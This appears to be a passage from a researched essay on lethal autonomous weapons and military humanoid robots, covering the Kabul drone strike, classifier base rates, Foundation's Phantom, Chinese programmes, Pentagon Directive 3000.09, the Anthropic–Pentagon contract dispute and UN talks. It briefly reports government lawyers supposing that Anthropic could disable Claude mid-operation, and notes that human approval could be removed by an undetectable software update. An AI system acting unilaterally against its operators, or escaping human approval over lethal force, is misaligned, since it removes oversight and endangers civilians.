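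On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, US drone operators were looking for another attacker. They followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours. They saw its driver collect a bag, and later saw men load containers. The operators thought the containers held explosives, and they fired a missile when the driver pulled into a courtyard. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization, and the containers probably held water. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

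General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, at first called it a righteous strike. The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September. Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found no violation of the law and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. Once the analysts believed they were watching a bomber, they took everything the man did as evidence that he was one.

In the Kabul case, the operators correctly detected and recognised the man, the car and the containers, and had hours to think about them. They misjudged what he was doing, which is the part that Sharkey thought needed a human. They had common sense, but used it to build a convincing story out of innocent errands, which is what Arkin meant by scenario fulfilment.

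Said's review also found that the team had missed a child who was visible in the courtyard on the video about two minutes before the missile was launched. A simple detector might have done better, because the team's theory about the driver would not have influenced it, and it could have drawn a box round the small figure on the screen. Even then, the strike might not have been called off.

People also misjudge surrender. In December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Gaza City shot three Israeli hostages who had escaped their captors. They were shirtless, and one carried a stick with a white cloth on it. The army said the shooting broke its rules of engagement. A machine with even the crude hand-and-flag rules described above might not have shot them, though Hamas could also have easily exploited those rules.

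Cases like these are easy to collect, but we can't calculate an error rate from them because armies don't count how often soldiers look at someone and judge correctly. Claims that robots already do better than soldiers are therefore no better supported than claims that they do worse.

### What "95% accurate" means

Suppose that 2,000 people live in an area and 100 of them are combatants. A classifier correctly identifies 95% of the combatants and 95% of the civilians. It flags 95 combatants and 5% of the 1,900 civilians, which is another 95 people, so half of those it flags are civilians.

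Now suppose that most of the combatants leave, and only 20 remain:

| Combatants among 2,000 people | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged people who are combatants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| 20 | 19 | 99 | 16% |

The software is the same in both rows. In the second row, an army that attacked everyone the software flagged would kill five civilians for each combatant.

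The general formula uses *p* for the share of combatants in the population, *s* for the share of combatants that the classifier correctly flags, and *t* for the share of civilians that it correctly leaves alone. The chance that a flagged person is a combatant is then:

*s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *p*))

When *p* is small, *t* matters far more than *s*. For nine in ten flagged people to be combatants, the classifier would have to classify 99.4% of civilians correctly in the first row and 99.9% in the second. No system described here has come close to demonstrating either rate on real people. The classifier's errors alone are enough to produce a result similar to the one in the farmer's valley, where the sensors were flawless.

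Overall accuracy can be worthless. If 20 of 2,000 people were combatants, a program that labelled everyone a civilian would be 99% accurate but would miss every combatant. Anyone who quotes an accuracy figure should therefore also give the number of people in each group and the errors for each.

Newspaper readers could easily take the phrase "90% accurate", as applied to Lavender, in two ways that imply very different error rates. If it means that 90% of the people selected were really militants, then one in ten people on the list was there by mistake. If it means that the system was right about 90% of militants and 90% of everyone else, then in the area with 100 combatants it would have flagged 90 of them along with 190 civilians, and two-thirds of its list would have been wrong.

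The weapon detector's precision was measured on a test set in which about 80% of the images contained a weapon, leaving few chances for a false alarm. On an ordinary street, where hardly anyone is armed, a larger share of its alarms would be false, set off by objects such as umbrellas and telephones.

A second classifier, also right 95% of the time, could reduce the 190 people flagged in the first row to about 90 combatants and 5 civilians, but only if it made its mistakes independently of the first. Two programs that have both learned to associate rifles with insurgents will both misidentify a farmer who carries one. A human reviewer can provide an independent check if he has more than 20 seconds and looks at something the software did not.

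A model's ability to judge legal status is harder to test than the tasks above, because the testers need to know the right answers. An annotator can identify a rifle from a photograph, but can't tell from one whether someone is a "civilian taking a direct part in hostilities", since that depends on what the person did before it was taken, why, and whether he has stopped. If annotators guess from his clothes, a score of 95% measures how often the model's answers match their guesses.

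A useful test would follow people for hours in the kind of place where an army meant to use the weapon, and the testers would have established each person's status by other means. It would include armed farmers, wounded men with rifles beside them, and enemies dressed as civilians. Trained soldiers would judge the same footage as the machine. Actors could play many of these parts. Establishing the truth about real people takes longer. In Ahmadi's case it took the Pentagon 19 days, with reporters talking to his family and employer.

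## Humanoid robots return to the military, 2017 to December 2026

In April 2017, two years after the DARPA finals, Russian deputy prime minister Dmitry Rogozin posted a video of a humanoid robot, FEDOR, firing pistols with both hands. Russian engineers had developed FEDOR largely for rescue work. Rogozin wrote that Russia was creating useful artificial intelligence, not a Terminator.

Firing a pistol accurately takes a firm grip and a steady arm, so the video was some evidence of good motor control, but not of an ability to decide whom to shoot. An operator in a special suit could make FEDOR copy his movements, and the video did not make clear how much of the aiming the robot did by itself. In August 2019, FEDOR flew to the International Space Station. Soon after it came back, its developer said it would not return, because its long legs were of no use on spacewalks.

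### The pledge not to arm robots

In October 2022, six robotics companies published an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. The signatories included Boston Dynamics, which had built PETMAN and Atlas, and the Chinese company Unitree. The companies feared that people would lose trust in robots if weapons appeared on machines that anyone could buy.

The pledge still allowed the companies to sell robots to armies for work such as carrying supplies or inspecting tunnels. The companies promised to review buyers' plans where possible, but the pledge did not bind the buyers, so one who later mounted a gun on a robot would not be breaking it. The companies set no penalties for breaking the pledge and appointed nobody to check compliance. They also said in the letter that they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves.

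A pledge also cannot control how the knowledge behind a robot spreads. Reuters' *From dance floor to war* reported that Unitree had based its best-selling robot dogs on innovations that the US military financed. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son* reported that the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies in February 2026. The listing does not prove that Unitree armed a robot or broke its pledge.

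### Foundation's Phantom

The pledge also did not bind companies that never signed it. Foundation Future Industries started in San Francisco in April 2024, and its founders saw their competitors' refusal as an opportunity. One of them, the former Marine Mike LeBlanc, said the company was open to attaching guns or other weapons to its robots, according to The San Francisco Standard's *An SF startup is pitching Trump on militarizing humanoid robots* (2025). The company was not testing an armed version at the time.

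Foundation's first robot, the Phantom MK-1, is 175 cm tall and weighs 80 kg. According to The Next Web, it walks at 1.7 metres a second and has eight cameras. Software built around a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, turns a general instruction into movements. Foundation says its policy is that a person makes the final decision on lethal force.

Published accounts differ on basic facts. The Next Web puts the robot's load at 20 kg, while Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, puts it at 40 kg. 24 Канал's *США планують масово виробляти гуманоїдних роботів, які підуть попереду солдатів* gives a lease price of $100,000 a year, a purchase price of $150,000 and a price of about $300,000 for government customers.

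A TIME reporter visiting in February 2026 saw the Phantom holding a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica rifle, according to an article reprinted in The Independent (Uganda) as *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026). LeBlanc said the aim was for it to use any weapon that a person can, which is much harder than holding one. In July, Sankaet Pathak, the chief executive, gave an interview for Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026). According to a Turkish summary, DonanımHaber's *Savaş alanında yeni dönem*, he said that tests of weapon use could begin the following year.

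The company mainly demonstrated its robot's military use with mortars. TecnoAndroid's *Foundation, stipendi saltati alla startup di robot di Eric Trump* describes a May 2026 video in which a person hands the robot a round and the robot slowly lowers it. Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) reported that during a visit in July, the robot failed to load mortar shells in 15 minutes. Scott Patterson, a former Marine who runs another robotics company, watched a video of the demonstration and said an automatic turret would do the job without a humanoid.

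### Whose $24 million?

In April 2026, a Fox Business presenter announced that Foundation had just secured a $24 million contract with the Pentagon. Pathak was on the programme with Eric Trump, the president's son, who is an investor in the company and its chief strategy adviser. A month earlier, TIME had described the same sum as the combined value of research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force.

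Federal spending records list no such contract for Foundation, according to Focal News. They list four contracts, worth $3.22 million in total, that the Florida company Boardwalk Robotics won before Foundation bought it in late 2024. Boardwalk's research partner was IHMC, the institute whose Atlas came second in the DARPA finals. In 2025, IHMC won a Navy contract worth about $24 million.

The similar sums suggest that Foundation was counting its partner's contract as its own. IBTimes UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Military Robot Startup Touted $24M Pentagon Deal*, which cites reporting by WIRED, also traces the money to Boardwalk and IHMC. Foundation did gain a connection to military research when it bought Boardwalk, and it based the Phantom MK-1 on Boardwalk's humanoid, Alex. But the contracts pay for research and tests, and none is known to be an order for a fleet of robots.

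### Did the Phantoms reach Ukraine?

Foundation said it sent two Phantoms to Ukraine in February 2026 to test them in logistics and reconnaissance. TIME reported this, and many outlets repeated it. eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* (2026) said it might be the first known test of a humanoid at the front, and The Next Web treated it as real testing in a war zone.

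Craig Smith, an independent journalist who accompanied the team, said instead that the robots never crossed the border. TecnoAndroid adds that they got stuck on the Polish side. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology organization, told reporters that no demonstration had taken place. LeBlanc then wrote that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo" to Brave1, but still referred to a pilot demonstration at an unnamed place.

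Pathak has been more definite. According to Головне в Україні's *В Україні випробовують гуманоїдів для війни проти Росії*, he told CNBC that the robot had shown it could deliver and collect loads, and the company said the US government had supported the tests. The Ukrainian and American defence ministries declined to comment. In September, Pathak was still describing pilot programmes in Ukraine in which robots moved objects.

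Smith's account deserves more weight than the articles that contradict it, because they mostly repeat Foundation's claims. Robots could have entered Ukraine later or by another route without Brave1 knowing. But no independent source has yet confirmed that a Phantom did any work there, and even Foundation does not claim that one fought.

### The production goal and the MK2

Foundation's published targets were 40 robots in 2025, 10,000 in 2026 and 50,000 by the end of 2027. In September 2026, Pathak said the company had deployed about ten robots, some with the Air Force and some in car factories. Its San Francisco plant could build 300 to 500 a year. At that rate, making 10,000 would take at least 20 years. Pathak conceded that many of the earlier aims were "pretty ambitious".

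The second model, the Phantom MK2, was due in April but appeared on 18 November. According to company figures cited by the Korean reporter 이 (2026) in *자기 몸무게만큼 짐 운반…90kg '괴력 휴머노이드'*, the robot is 183 cm tall, weighs 88 kg, carries up to 90 kg and runs for four to six hours on one charge. It is rated IP67, meaning that dust cannot get in and that it can survive a short time under water.

РБК-Україна's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* reported that the Phantom MK2's parts cost half as much as before, and that its new control software can learn some tasks from 60 human demonstrations. Foundation says it learned in Ukraine that robots need stronger joints, more battery life and the ability to get up after a fall, and it attributes several of the improvements to these lessons. Engineers could have learned all of this from tests in San Francisco, so the improvements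 do not confirm the trip to Ukraine.

Foundation plans to begin production early in 2027, if it has the money. It missed payroll on 30 October, IBTimes UK reported, citing CNBC, and had paid staff about two days late in August. Pathak had borrowed $4.6 million from the company in 2025, the same amount that a company in his name paid for a house that October. While staff waited for their wages, he was seeking hundreds of millions of dollars from investors at a $3 billion valuation.

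Others had disputed the company's statements before. In 2024, General Motors denied agreeing to invest in Foundation or ordering $300 million of robots. LeBlanc said he was embarrassed that the marketing material existed.

### The US Army's contest

Meanwhile, the US Army launched a contest in September 2025, xTechHumanoid, to find out what the whole industry can do. It offered up to $490,000 in prizes and $1.25 million in possible follow-on awards (Hepburn, 2025, *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*). The possible roles for the robots included reconnaissance, clearing obstacles, handling hazardous materials, and attack and defence in towns.

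Kent, who wrote the Army's account of the contest, reported 103 written entries. The Army chose ten finalists, and nine demonstrated their technology at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, on 9 and 10 September 2026. The Army picked five winners on 11 September.

Only one of the five winners, IHMC, had entered a complete humanoid, according to 24 Канал's *Військові гуманоїди виходять із лабораторій*. Foundation had developed the Phantom from this robot, Alex. The Army said Alex had shock-resistant joints, armour, and a mixture of AI and human control. Two other winners, ACES Group and Hydroplane, work on power supplies. Ras Labs makes fingertip sensors that detect force and slipping, and Velocity Explorations writes software that turns a commander's intentions into separate actions for a robot.

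The requirements were far beyond any of this. Terrill (2026), in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, reported that one competitor called them "beyond what is possible". Alex's developers publish much lower figures:

| | Contest requirement | Alex |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 28 mph (45 km/h) | Over 5.4 km/h |
| Load | 50 lb (23 kg) | Over 15 kg |
| Operating time | 24 hours | Over 2 hours |

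Reuters reported that robots at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026 ran the 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt, but they carried nothing and needed power for only about ten seconds. The Phantom MK2 would exceed the required load if the company's figure is right, but it would still need four to six charges to get through a day. PETMAN's sponsors had also wanted 24 hours of operation, almost 20 years earlier.

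Alex also collapsed, according to Terrill. One fall does not show how often the robot falls, and its shock-resistant joints suggest that IHMC expected some falls. Still, Alex was the best complete humanoid in the contest, and its team had been working on balance since the DARPA challenge.

The Army presented the contest as a survey, with no commitment to buy. Alex Miller, its chief technology officer, said the contest let the Army look over the industry without spending years on studies. The military group that ran the contest with the Army is now working on power and energy.

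### What China has shown

Chinese companies accounted for about 95% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, according to a Bank of America estimate that Reuters quoted. Reuters also reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, patents, academic papers and company documents, and found that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) was testing humanoids and planning to use them in war. It found no evidence that an operational PLA unit had an armed humanoid.

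The purchases were small. The PLA advertised for one humanoid robot in May 2025, but Reuters could not establish whether anyone had filled the order. In June 2026, the PLA budgeted about $300,000 for a system to collect camera, radar and movement data for training humanoids.

The plans were more ambitious. In August 2025, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology modelled an assault on an occupied building. Six robots, divided between two teams, cleared it room by room alongside soldiers. The robots could be humanoids, robot dogs or vehicles. The researchers thought the equipment might exist in five to ten years. Their paper did not specify the robots' weapons, their rules of engagement, or what they should do when they met civilians, who are likely to be in such a building.

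An article in July 2025 in PLA Daily, the army's official newspaper, argued that humanoids could eventually move from supporting roles to the main fighting. It also discussed how a robot might receive permission to fire at a living target that a human had verified, which would keep a person in the loop at least for identification. Contributors to the newspaper also warned that summer that faulty humanoids might kill indiscriminately, and called for research into the ethics and law of using them. In August 2026, two days after the Beijing games ended, PLA Daily urged researchers to move new technology from laboratories to military training grounds faster.

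On 2 December 2026, the military channel of Chinese state television released footage of a humanoid in body armour, timed for the Zhuhai air show. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the robot working with three four-legged "robot wolves" at a weapons testing ground. It squatted on one leg and waved to the wolves to show that the way was clear. The gesture was presumably meant for viewers, because the robot carried a communications node that linked the machines.

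The humanoid also crawled forward and placed an explosive tube of the kind engineers use to blow gaps in obstacles. Prototypes have specialized roles as combat engineers, scouts and chemical defence troops. The humanoid doesn't fire a gun in any of the tasks Global Times describes, but one of the wolves is designed to carry explosives and blow itself up.

In another demonstration, a reporter put on a wearable control device, and the robot copied her as she moved her arms, squatted and walked. She said the humanoid "brain" was not yet good enough, so for now people could use the machine to apply their own experience at the front. Norinco, the state arms company, also offers teleoperation for its humanoid Fuxi, which it advertises for sentry duty and reconnaissance.

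A Norinco spokesman said the robot at Zhuhai could navigate and patrol autonomously. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military analyst, told Global Times that, judging from the video, it still needs human control to avoid obstacles. The two statements may describe different conditions, since following a known patrol route is easier than crossing rubble. Song's opinion is notable because Global Times is a state newspaper that otherwise praised the robot.

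Videos are weak evidence of what either army has. In December 2025, the PLA's Eastern Theater Command released an AI-generated montage of humanoids and robot dogs overwhelming Taiwan's defences. The Next Web noted that France 24 had also exposed viral videos of a Chinese humanoid army as fakes.

### The American import ban

In July 2026 the United States banned most imports of new humanoid robot models. The government wanted an independent supply chain, which it considered critical to "dominating on the battlefield". A robot counts as foreign-made unless American components make up more than 65% of its total cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029.

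The rule affects American manufacturers too. Foundation buys some of its parts from China and has had to make changes to comply. Pathak expected the ban to fail without more investment in American suppliers, and compared it to the country's earlier trouble with electric vehicles and drones. He has an interest in such investment, but he is right that a ban on Chinese robots will not by itself create American suppliers of motors and gears. The ban could make military humanoids more expensive in the short term.

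### Legs and hands against wheels and tracks

LeBlanc argues that armies should use humanoids because everything else armies use is designed for people. In CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?*, he said his robots would be able to get into Humvees, pick up an M4 rifle and stand behind a heavy machine gun, and that no other shape could use the whole arsenal.

The rifle is his weakest example. Its stock and trigger are designed for a human shoulder and finger, but an engineer who wants a machine to shoot can fix the gun to a motorized mount, which is steadier than a pair of arms and does not need to balance. Much the same is true of vehicles, because motors and software can work the controls without a robot in the driver's seat. A humanoid would be useful if an army had thousands of unmodified vehicles and wanted one kind of robot to drive, load and repair them all.

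Doors, stairs and ladders are better examples of where a human shape could help. Juo-Min Chou, a Taiwanese defence researcher, told Reuters that a robot with two hands and two feet could walk, climb and handle objects in buildings, tunnels and ships. She added that for simple reconnaissance or transport, robots with wheels, tracks or four legs would generally be cheaper and easier to use in large numbers. The results of the DARPA finals support this, since two of the top three robots did not rely on walking alone.

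Armies at war have so far chosen wheeled and tracked robots over humanoids. eWeek, citing Brave1's data, reported that Ukrainian forces used ground robots in more than 7,000 operations in January 2026, mostly to deliver ammunition, food and other supplies. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make these robots. Small flying drones can scout a building through its windows, but they cannot open a heavy door or carry out a wounded man.

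Power is a particular problem for humanoids because they use energy to keep their balance while standing, whereas a tracked vehicle can switch off its motors and stay where it is. In a Beijing half-marathon in April 2025, the winning humanoid needed three battery changes in 2 hours and 40 minutes, according to Greenbot's *China's robot runners stumble toward finish line in marathon tech showcase*. The newer Phantom has a 3 kWh battery. If it lasts four to six hours, the robot uses 500 to 750 watts on average, and a full day would take 12 to 18 kWh, which requires carrying spare batteries or a generator to the front.

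Falls are also more serious for a tall machine on two feet. Quartz's *China’s robot Olympics just ended* described robots at the 2025 games falling at the start of races and needing people to rescue them. Designers can make falls less damaging. Pathak said the first Phantom could withstand impacts of 12 to 15 G, where 1 G is the acceleration of gravity, and the second about 100 G. As a rough guide, the average deceleration in G is the height of a fall divided by the distance over which the object stops. A part that drops one metre experiences about 12 G if it lands on something soft and stops over 8 cm, and about 100 G if it hits concrete and stops within 1 cm. The improvement would matter a great deal outdoors if independent tests confirmed it.

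Cost may be a temporary objection. At $150,000, a Phantom is too expensive to lose often, and Pathak's target of less than $20,000 depends on mass production that he has not achieved. But a Chinese company, Noetix, was already selling a small humanoid that could run for $6,000 in 2025. Cheap humanoids would still have to compete with wheeled robots, which use fewer motors.

Some of the most promising uses are far from the fighting. LeBlanc told CBN that the greatest interest so far had been in maintaining aircraft, especially drones at scattered bases in the Pacific. Two humanoids could service a drone, climb back aboard and fly with it to the next base. The job requires hands and the ability to move around equipment made for people. The robots could draw power from the base and would not need weapons, but they would need better hands, which LeBlanc expects to be one of the biggest hardware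 problems.

Pathak's main argument for using humanoids in combat is that an army could send them into a building to reach a particular target instead of bombing the building, which could save the other people inside. But human legs and hands are most useful in the places where civilians live, and Sharkey's objection is strongest there. A humanoid clearing an apartment building, or an operator watching through its cameras, would have to recognize a frightened family, which a tracked gun in an empty field may not have to do.

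LeBlanc called it a "moral imperative" to send robots to war instead of soldiers, which is close to Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk. He also compared autonomous weapons to landmines, and argued that AI could only make better decisions than a mine or a pit with spikes. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because most countries have banned anti-personnel mines. It also sets a very low standard for a machine meant to replace a soldier.

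### When the link fails

All these plans rely on communications. A jammer drowns out the signals between a teleoperated robot and its operator with noise on the same frequencies, and thick walls and tunnels also weaken them. A humanoid may therefore have the worst connection inside buildings, where it should be most useful.

If the radio link fails, a wheeled carrier can stop, but a humanoid that stopped controlling its joints would fall over. Its onboard computer therefore has to keep it balanced without the link. The robot could then wait, walk back the way it came or finish its task. Teams at the DARPA finals had already relied on onboard software to cope with interrupted connections.

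A humanoid with this kind of autonomy could climb the stairs by itself and still be unable to fire until a person approved the target. But an enemy can then disarm it by jamming its link to that person. Soldiers relying on the robot for cover may be killed while it waits for approval. Their commander therefore has a strong reason to let it fire without the link, and he has another if the enemy already lets its own robots do so.

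In Ukraine, jamming has led drone makers to let software steer the final approach. TIME reported that drones there were already assessing targets and firing by themselves. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that the temptation to take people out of the loop was extremely strong, and that each side's uncertainty about the other made it worse.

An army can reduce the pressure while keeping control over when a robot fires. The Chinese communications node can use optical fibre, which radio jamming does not affect, although a cable limits how far a robot can go and may snag or break in a doorway. Relay robots can carry a signal deeper into a building. Commanders can also have a robot retreat or hold its fire when it loses contact, if no soldiers depend on it at that moment.

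Foundation promises to keep a person in charge of lethal decisions, whereas American policy requires only appropriate levels of human judgement. But the company also wants its robots to need less teleoperation over time. Once a robot can move through a building, recognize people and aim by itself, removing the human approval may take little more than a software change, and outside observers could not detect that change.

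## Rules for autonomous weapons, 2012 to November 2026

Under Pentagon Directive 3000.09, an American unit whose armed humanoid needs a person to approve each shot could not remove that requirement until senior officials had reviewed the change. The Defense Department issued the directive in November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, and revised it in January 2023.

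### What the American directive requires

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that the right level varies between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A commander can exercise judgement without manually controlling a weapon, by deciding where, when and why to use it and then letting it find its own targets.

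The rules on testing are more concrete. Developers must show, in realistic trials, that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. It must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for instructions. Operators need controls they can understand and a clear way to turn the weapon on and off. If new software or machine learning changes how the weapon behaves, developers must test it again.

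Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second.

This review is not required for semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects, or weapons that use jamming or other non-lethal means against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if the military need is urgent.

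A weapon that selects and kills people can pass the review, so the directive is not a ban. It is also only department policy, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. Since the 2024 defense budget act, however, the department has had to tell Congress about any change within 30 days. The January 2023 text was still in force at the end of February 2026, when a contract between the department and OpenAI cited it by date.

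### An armed humanoid in three modes

A humanoid with a rifle could fall under quite different rules depending on its software:

| Mode | Who chooses the target | Status under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated | The operator, who also aims and fires | Neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous | No |
| Human-approved | Software proposes a person, and the operator approves | Semi-autonomous | No, on two conditions |
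| Self-targeting | Software, after activation | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

The law of war and the ordinary legal review of new weapons apply in every row. None of the rules depend on whether the robot can balance or climb stairs by itself.

Under American policy, a robot whose targets a human approves is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it picks its own targets. A manufacturer cannot avoid the review by delivering the robot with such a mode switched off. If the robot loses communications, it must not attack anyone the operator has not already selected, even though this lets an enemy prevent attacks on new targets by jamming it.

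The exemption for defensive weapons would not apply to a humanoid that chooses which people to attack, because it covers attacks on objects, not people. The three officials would need evidence that the robot could respond correctly to armed farmers and wounded soldiers, and no published test provides any. But they would not have to reject the robot merely because it targets people.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

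In early 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, tried to hold the Pentagon to a stricter rule than the directive. It had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, and the military used Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. These terms restricted what its customer could do, unlike the 2022 promise by robot makers not to arm their own products.

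In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to give up its two exceptions, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current AI models were too unreliable to run them. Anthropic, he said, would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that the company had offered to work with the department on reliability, but that the department had not accepted.

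Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, wrote that the department did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said it had offered to acknowledge in writing the existing laws and its own policy on autonomous weapons. According to Anthropic, the offer came with legal wording that would have let the department disregard those safeguards.

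Both sides could cite the directive. The department could call Anthropic's limit unnecessary, because the required tests should keep Claude out of a weapon if it is too unreliable. Anthropic could answer that if the department has no wish to use an unreliable model in a weapon, it loses nothing by promising not to.

However, the promise would have given a private company a say, possibly during a war, in whether a particular missile defence or drone counted as fully autonomous. Voters cannot remove a supplier's chief executive as they can the government that commands an army. On the other hand, a policy that the customer can waive or rewrite gives little protection to a supplier that expects its product to kill the wrong people.

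On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defence work. Anthropic sued on 9 March in California and in Washington. It argued that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety, and that Congress had meant the supply-chain laws to prevent sabotage by adversaries.

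Government lawyers replied that refusing a contract term is business conduct, not protected speech. They also argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation if it believed the military had violated one of the company's limits. Anthropic officials said in court papers that the company could not do this once Claude was running on the military's systems.

The early rulings differed. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures because they appeared to be unlawful retaliation, though she noted that the department was free to stop using Claude. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law, giving more weight to the military's control over its suppliers during a conflict than to Anthropic's financial losses. Both rulings dealt with the government's treatment of Anthropic, not with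 whether Claude was reliable enough for a weapon.

OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the department on the night of 27 February. Under the wording OpenAI published, its system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. But the department's directive requires appropriate human judgement, which need not mean human control over each attack. The clause therefore prohibits little that the policy allows, and it will prohibit less if the department relaxes the policy.

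### From expert meetings to an agreed text

Governments have been arguing at the United Nations about whether existing rules for autonomous weapons are enough. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held informal expert meetings on these weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which any member can attend.

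Meduza, citing the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that 26 of the 88 participants supported a complete ban on autonomous weapons in 2018, including Austria, Brazil and the Vatican. The United States, Russia, Japan and Israel did not. Russia was prepared to accept a Franco-German proposal for a political declaration about the human role in using such weapons, but that failed as well.

In 2019, the CCW's members adopted 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. They affirmed that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for their use, since accountability cannot pass to a machine. They also cautioned against anthropomorphizing the technology, which Sharkey had accused Arkin of doing with his "guilt" variable. The principles are not binding and do not identify any weapon that a state should give up.

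The Sixth Review Conference in 2021 agreed only to "intensify" the work, and the ICRC (2021) called this a missed opportunity. Two years later, the members gave the expert group the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The instrument could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric had already jointly appealed for a binding agreement by 2026 (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

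Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. According to the ICRC, 164 states voted in the Assembly's disarmament committee in 2023 for a resolution sponsored by Austria and 43 other states. The full Assembly passed it that December by 152 votes to four. The next year's resolution passed by 166 votes to three.

The General Assembly's resolutions also went further over time. In 2023 the Assembly requested a report from Guterres, and in 2024 it arranged consultations in New York. In October 2026, 163 states supported a call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). But the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations, and the United States had joined Russia in voting against the 2025 resolution.

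The expert group meanwhile worked on a draft under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, meeting formally for 30 days over three years. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft by August 2026, including 66 of the CCW's 128 members. The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September.

In den Bosch summarized the result for delegates preparing the November conference. He called it "monumental", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting. Besides the working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, the members had agreed that users need control and human judgement to comply with the law, and must be able to understand a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances. The text also lists ways to reduce risks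 throughout a weapon's life and measures to keep people accountable.

### What the text lost

Getting Russia, the United States and everyone else to agree meant weakening the report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described it as significantly watered down. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

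Brazil, Ireland and Norway listed provisions removed from earlier drafts, including requirements that the weapons be reliable and predictable and that investigators be able to trace what they did. Ireland regretted the loss of a reference to ethical perspectives. Brazil objected that the final text did not recognize an existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

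Two of the deletions matter especially for robots that can be changed through software. Norway had wanted a person to authorize any material change to a weapon's mission or targets, and Ireland had wanted a new legal review after a modification. France and the United States both listed modifications among the questions the experts had not had time to settle. The agreed text therefore does little about an overnight software update that lets a robot choose its own targets when a person previously had to approve them.

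States also disagree about the legal force of the surviving text. Before the adoption, Turkey said that "must" in the text only restates obligations a state already has. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, did not accept that these formulations reflect settled customary law. It also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty, according to the United Nations transcript.

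### Two prohibitions and a set of limits

The ICRC and many governments want a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. The ICRC says the aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons", whereas 26 states sought a complete ban in 2018.

One prohibition would cover unpredictable weapons. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes these as weapons whose operator cannot predict the outcome of using force, because of either their design or how someone uses them. A weapon that kept learning new targets after its release would be an obvious example.

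The difficulty is deciding how much a user must foresee. A user who launches a Harpy doesn't know which radar it will hit, so a rule requiring that knowledge would prohibit every autonomous weapon. A workable rule would probably require the user to foresee what kinds of things the weapon will attack, within what area and time, and how often it will go wrong. States would still have to agree on an acceptable error rate and how to test for it.

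The other prohibition would cover weapons that target people. An ICRC expert quoted by JURIST said that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", a version of the argument from dignity. There is also a practical reason for the prohibition, which is that a person can become protected in a second by being wounded or surrendering, while a tank is recognizable by its shape and stays a military object for as long as it works.

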